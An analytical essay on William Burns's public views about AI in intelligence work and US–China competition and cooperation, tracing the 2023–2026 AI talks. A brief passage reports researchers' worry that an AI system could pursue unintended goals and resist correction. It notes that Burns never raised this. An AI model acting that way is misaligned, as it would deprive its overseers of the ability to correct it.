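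Burns said throughout his time as director that the CIA would still need human sources. In *Foreign Affairs* he wrote that there would continue to be "secrets that only humans can collect". One reason he gave was that Xi and Putin rule through small circles of advisers, which makes their intentions both more important to learn and harder to discover. A satellite can photograph ships gathering near Taiwan, but learning what Xi has decided may require a source among the few people he has discussed it with.

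The fullest defence of this view since Burns left is *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs sources). Mulligan, speaking for himself and not the CIA, argues that human intelligence will become more valuable even though AI will make officers' lives harder. Following a trained officer used to require several teams and many hours of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. AI reduces the effort required and can search mostly innocent data for the few signs of espionage.

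Part of his argument is economic. Once, only countries with space programs could get satellite images, but now anyone can buy them. If AI makes other technical collection just as cheap, rival services will know many of the same things, and an advantage will come from what human sources can add. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models made fortunes from people who relied on instinct. Now every serious gambler has a model, so the advantage increasingly comes from human insight.

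He also expects AI to fill electronic communications with fakes. Suppose a government generates ten deepfake phone calls for every real call worth intercepting. An eavesdropping service might record them all without knowing which were real, but a source inside the government could know which calls took place. Mulligan thinks old methods of passing information in person will become more useful if AI also makes electronic messages less secure.

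The argument about fakes is persuasive, though Mulligan warns that a human source could also use a language model to invent plausible reports and a false document to support them. The economic argument supports a weaker conclusion than Burns's. Mulligan says it would hold even if the total amount of human intelligence fell and AI produced better intelligence overall. It also leaves out the effect of surveillance, which may make reports from a source in Beijing so dangerous to obtain that the CIA gets fewer of them, even as each one becomes more valuable.

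The secrets that Burns said "only humans can collect" involve two people, the source who knows the secret and the officer who persuades the source to share it. AI is more likely to take over some of the officer's work than the source's. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes that AI could hold hundreds of early conversations with possible sources at once, which no officer could do, and then make recruitment pitches based on each person's grievances. Mulligan cites studies in which AI models rival humans at persuasion in limited settings.

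The CIA had already begun to make first contact without an officer present. Burns told the Ditchley audience that the agency's first Telegram video, which explained to Russians how to contact it safely, had 2.5 million views in a week. But someone considering betraying a government may want to trust a person before taking the risk. SCSP would leave the relationship with the source and the difficult judgements to human officers. Mulligan told Defense One (2026) that human intelligence would need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future. Burns's claim is stronger for sources than for officers. Only a person can sit in Xi's inner circle, but the officer's part in recruitment could shrink a great deal even if it doesn't disappear.

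### AI and the analysts

Burns wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "AI won't replace human analysts, but it is already empowering them." He expected software to process huge amounts of material and analysts to judge what mattered to policymakers. He had gone a little further at Ditchley, saying that AI could find patterns the human mind can't.

The uses of AI that the CIA disclosed during his term fit this division of labour because they all come before the analyst's judgement. In a paper for the Aspen Institute, Jennifer Ewbank, who had led the agency's work on digital innovation, wrote that the CIA used AI to sort, translate and transcribe material so that analysts could get through it faster (Ewbank 2024). She singled out a platform called OSIRIS.

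Writers in the CIA's journal were less sure that the division would last. John Galascione titled a 2023 article, which Mulligan cites, *The End of Human Intelligence Analysis—Better Start Preparing*. By contrast, in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published within weeks of Burns's essay, Zachery Tyson Brown called generative AI "brittle, untested, and untrustworthy" and warned that agencies could make themselves vulnerable by depending on it too much.

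Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, give AI a much larger role than Burns did. Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and the journal listed the other two as strategists in the agency's digital directorate. They propose three phases:

- AI automates repetitive tasks and processes data, while officers check the results.
- AI becomes a collaborator that combines many kinds of data, while officers guide its hypotheses and question its conclusions.
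- AI becomes a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, develops strategies and finds opportunities to influence adversaries without waiting for instructions. Officers supervise it and make the final decisions.

Burns's description of AI fits the first phase and part of the second. In the last phase, the analysts keep their jobs and authority, but AI does much of the thinking that Burns reserved for people. The article is a proposal and reports no trials. Grunspan and colleagues say their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI.

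The line between digesting and judging is also less clear than Burns suggested. If software selects 20 of 10,000 Chinese documents for an analyst, that selection is already a judgement about which ones matter. The analyst can assess the 20 soundly and still miss the most important document because the software left it out. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI has already begun to change how analysts think and decide. Outsiders cannot tell how far this has gone at the CIA, because the agency does not publish how many analysts it has or how often they overrule their software.

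A 2022 case shows the possible benefits and limits of Burns's plan. TechInsights, a Canadian company, revealed that China's leading chipmaker had produced a 7-nanometre chip, which was more advanced than outsiders expected. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert on Chinese technology, told the Times that the news had surprised the US government. An American official replied that the intelligence agencies had already judged the chipmaker capable of making such chips. Another senior official said that analysts were overlooking valuable unclassified sources in China. AI can read far more of those sources than analysts can, but it helps only if the agencies take unclassified material seriously. Goodrich thought the agencies also had to learn to talk to people throughout the supply chain, as a Wall Street analyst would.

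### Faster adoption under Ratcliffe

Burns's successor, Ratcliffe, has answered the senators' 2021 question about security and speed more bluntly than Burns did. He said that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the CIA had to be aggressive (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). He thereby accepts that some of the new tools will fail, even though a mistake at the CIA can expose a source.

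Ratcliffe also reorganised the offices that buy and run the CIA's technology. According to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026), the digital innovation office became the Directorate of Mission Systems, which focuses on cybersecurity and data infrastructure. The agency made offensive cyber operations a core mission and set out to buy commercial technology faster. Ratcliffe cited recent operations in Venezuela and the Middle East as examples of what technology could do. He did not cite China, where ubiquitous surveillance makes spying much harder.

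These changes continue what Burns started, including his effort to work more closely with private companies. They do not show whether AI has given the CIA better intelligence on Beijing. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* argues that the main constraint is now the agencies' working methods, because AI has sped up some stages of intelligence work more than others. Software can draft a report in minutes, but someone still has to check it and get it to a policymaker. In 2023 officials told the Times that the spy agencies were struggling to deliver information on Chinese technology as quickly as they wanted, and faster software addresses only part of that delay.

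## Where Burns wanted cooperation with China

In his July 2023 lecture at Ditchley, Burns called technology both a main arena of competition and a field "in which some basic partnership is crucial to set rules of the road". He wanted these rules to increase the benefits of new technologies and reduce their dangers. He did not name the partner, but he almost certainly meant China, because he had just said that strategic competition too often got in the way of cooperation on global problems.

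That sentence is the core of his public case for sharing rules with China. He did not propose a particular rule or say which technology to start with, partly because a CIA director does not make foreign policy. The Ditchley Foundation wrote in its summary of the lecture that "most important is the need to innovate faster and better than our rivals", which puts winning above rule-making. Burns himself said that competition made cooperation harder, "but we're going to have to do both", and did not rank one above the other.

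Burns later put less emphasis on partnership. His *Foreign Affairs* essay of January 2024 reused much of the lecture but left out the line about partnership on technology. In April 2024 he spoke at the George W. Bush Presidential Center, and the transcript in Russia Matters' *CIA Director Burns on Ukraine* (2024) contains no call for shared rules. He said in that talk that China's leaders were determined to win the competition in technology, and that the United States was "quite capable of winning" too.

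### What he said about the dangers of AI

Burns warned at Ditchley that computing was advancing along a "hockey stick" curve, slowly at first and then steeply, and was outpacing people's "capacity to govern" its use. The dangers he described came from how people might misuse powerful technologies, and his main example was biotechnology.

Many AI researchers also worry that an AI system could pursue goals its developers never intended and resist correction. Burns did not raise this danger in the Georgia Tech or Ditchley speeches, in the essay, or in his 2024 and 2025 interviews. In both interviews he described AI as a tool for his officers and analysts. When each interviewer asked what kept him awake at night, he said it was the risk to his officers.

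The idea was fairly well known by then. A month before the Ditchley lecture, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Burns's silence is weak evidence of his private opinion, because neither interviewer asked him about it. But it would be wrong to cite him as having warned that AI could escape human control.

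### The limits he put on the rivalry

Burns favoured de-risking over decoupling, which meant cutting economic ties. For him, de-risking included protecting America's lead in technology. At Ditchley he called decoupling "foolish". In the essay he attributed de-risking to "American policymakers" and dropped the word "foolish".

De-risking is easiest to distinguish from decoupling when a country is buying. If the United States finds a second source of medical supplies, China loses some sales but trade continues. To protect a lead in AI, however, the United States has to refuse to sell some products, above all its best chips. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the American aim as "de-risk, not to decouple". Yet Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military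 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy was the second-tier H200, and only under licence. Bessent added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. In AI hardware, the two countries are nearing the decoupling that Burns opposed.

He also tried to distinguish China's leaders from its people. At Ditchley he credited the Chinese people with their country's transformation over five decades and reserved his criticism for President Xi. The distinction is useful to the CIA, which needs Chinese citizens to share secrets with it.

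Burns also distinguished between China's growth and its behaviour. He said that the issue was "not China's rise per se, but the actions which accompany it", such as threats to Taiwan. This implies that Beijing could improve relations by changing its conduct without becoming weaker. Protecting a technological edge is harder to reconcile with that message, since it means limiting what China can do. Burns did not say which restrictions would end if China behaved as he wanted.

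### The intelligence channels and the 2023 visit

At Ditchley, Burns said that the CIA had tried to "quietly strengthen intelligence channels with China, including through my own travels". He said these discreet contacts between the two countries' intelligence services helped to prevent misunderstandings and "inadvertent collisions", and supported the work of diplomats.

A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that Burns secretly visited Beijing in May 2023. A US official said Burns met his Chinese counterparts and stressed the need to keep intelligence channels open. Relations were poor at the time. The United States had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed a trip to Beijing, which he made in June.

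AI is not known to have come up in the meetings. The official who described them did not mention it, and Burns did not connect AI with the channels in either the lecture or the essay. The visit is good evidence that he acted on his belief in talking to rivals, but not that he pursued the technology partnership he had called for.

### Can rivals agree on rules for AI?

Treating AI as a contest may make that partnership harder to build. A government that thinks coming second would be disastrous will hesitate to delay a new model for safety tests. It may also hide a dangerous flaw, because describing it could reveal what its models can do. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries' race for supremacy could drive humanity "off a cliff". President Trump gave an example of this problem in September 2026, when he said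 he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons while remaining rivals. They set up a hotline in 1963, banned most nuclear tests the same year, and capped their long-range missile launchers in 1972. Spying helped because each side could count the other's launchers by satellite instead of taking its word. Burns's larger budget for China could likewise make an agreement on AI easier if it helped Washington learn whether Beijing was keeping its promises.

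AI is harder to check than missiles. Satellites can find a large data center, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger showed, but they cannot show which model is running inside or how its developers tested it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. A promise about how a country trains its AI models could fail in the same way.

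Rules for avoiding accidents require less trust. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies also agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near one another. Each could see whether the other was complying, and neither wanted a collision. Burns's phrases "rules of the road" and "inadvertent collisions" suggest this kind of agreement more than a treaty limiting AI development. If so, his two positions are compatible, because countries can compete to build better models while warning each other about accidents. The positions conflict if a rule would slow the leading country, and Burns never said whether he would accept such a rule.

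Some contact between the two sides has continued through years of rivalry. In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman drew on seven years of unofficial talks on AI and national security. He and his host discussed concerns both countries share, including the use of AI in cyberattacks and to create biological threats. Unofficial talks can identify such common interests, but governments would have to agree to any rules themselves.

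### US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no agreement. That November in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Burns, who was still CIA director, had called for shared rules of this kind, though this one probably required neither country to give up much.

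The talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first meeting took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

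Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai considered it practical to use trade negotiators for talks on AI, because the negotiators already met often. The scholars expected this to steer the talks towards export controls and the governance of AI models. But if safety becomes one more item to bargain over, a dispute about tariffs could stop the talks on AI as well.

At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it does not limit the talks to machines smarter than people. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military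 crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent gave much the same reason for the dialogue as Burns had given for his intelligence channels, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times reported that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would go much further than a hotline because it could change how companies develop AI.

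As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that received an AI warning from its rival would have to decide whether to believe it and act on it. Burns said in April 2024 that the United States had given Russia accurate intelligence about a coming Islamic State attack on an entertainment center in Moscow, and that the Russian services had not acted on it.

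Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. On November 20, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

This pledge covers more than the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons but is also vaguer. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions" and later said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a commander could approve an operation and let AI choose the individual targets. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work.

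In the same interview, Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Like Burns at Ditchley, he combined competition with cooperation. The 2026 talks show that the two governments can discuss AI safety despite their rivalry, but the talks have not yet produced a public rule requiring either country to give up an advantage. Such a rule would be a much harder test of Burns's position.

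### The Chinese state press replies

China Daily responded to the *Foreign Affairs* essay within days. In *CIA chief shows US is truculently set in its ways*, Zhang (2024) accused the CIA of "reinforcing the anxieties that have convulsed policymakers in Washington" instead of helping them find a less hostile policy. He did not discuss AI and ignored what Burns had written about de-risking and contacts with Beijing. But those passages were short, and a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the essay was mostly about competition.

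Zhang mainly criticized "strategic declassification", the practice of publishing selected secrets to undercut a rival, which he called disinformation. His example was the claim by Burns and other officials that China was considering sending weapons to Russia. Beijing denied the claim, and Zhang wrote that Washington gave no evidence for it.

In the essay, Burns wrote that Russia was getting weapons from Iran and North Korea but "critical components" from China. This fits Zhang's view that the warning was false. It would fit equally well if China had considered sending weapons and decided against it, perhaps because the United States had made the plan public. Outsiders cannot tell which is right without seeing the intelligence. They would have the same difficulty if Washington accused Beijing of breaking an agreement on AI and kept its evidence secret.

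### Since leaving office

Burns has sharply criticised the Trump administration since January 2025. According to the Washington Examiner's *Former CIA Director Burns accuses Trump administration*, he accused it of a "campaign of retribution", and a spokesperson for the director of national intelligence replied that he was objecting to "accountability and transparency".

Burns discussed the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an interview with Amy Mackinnon of the Financial Times, published on January 9, 2026, and quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-CIA director warns Trump's 'dangerous' policies play 'right into the hands'*. He called its execution "superb" but feared that the operation encouraged a world in which might makes right and a few powerful leaders divide up spheres of influence. He said this "plays right into the hands of our rivals in Moscow and Beijing"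 and undercuts American allies. Burns was talking about the consequences of the Venezuela operation, though AlterNet's headline applied the phrase to Trump's policies in general.

He also told Mackinnon that the government badly needed reform, but that the administration's staff cuts had largely served to traumatise people. He said that "imitating autocrats" was not a winning formula.

The remark about allies follows from a view he expressed in April 2024, when he called America's network of allies a "huge asset" against China and described China and Russia as "lonelier countries". If he was right, a policy that drives allies away weakens the United States even if its AI models stay ahead.

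None of the remarks AlterNet quoted concern AI, and the interview came four months before Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks. Burns's dislike of "big guys sitting around a small table, cutting deals" would not rule out a channel for reporting accidents, which takes nothing from other countries. The objection would be stronger if Washington and Beijing began setting AI rules that their allies and partners had to accept.
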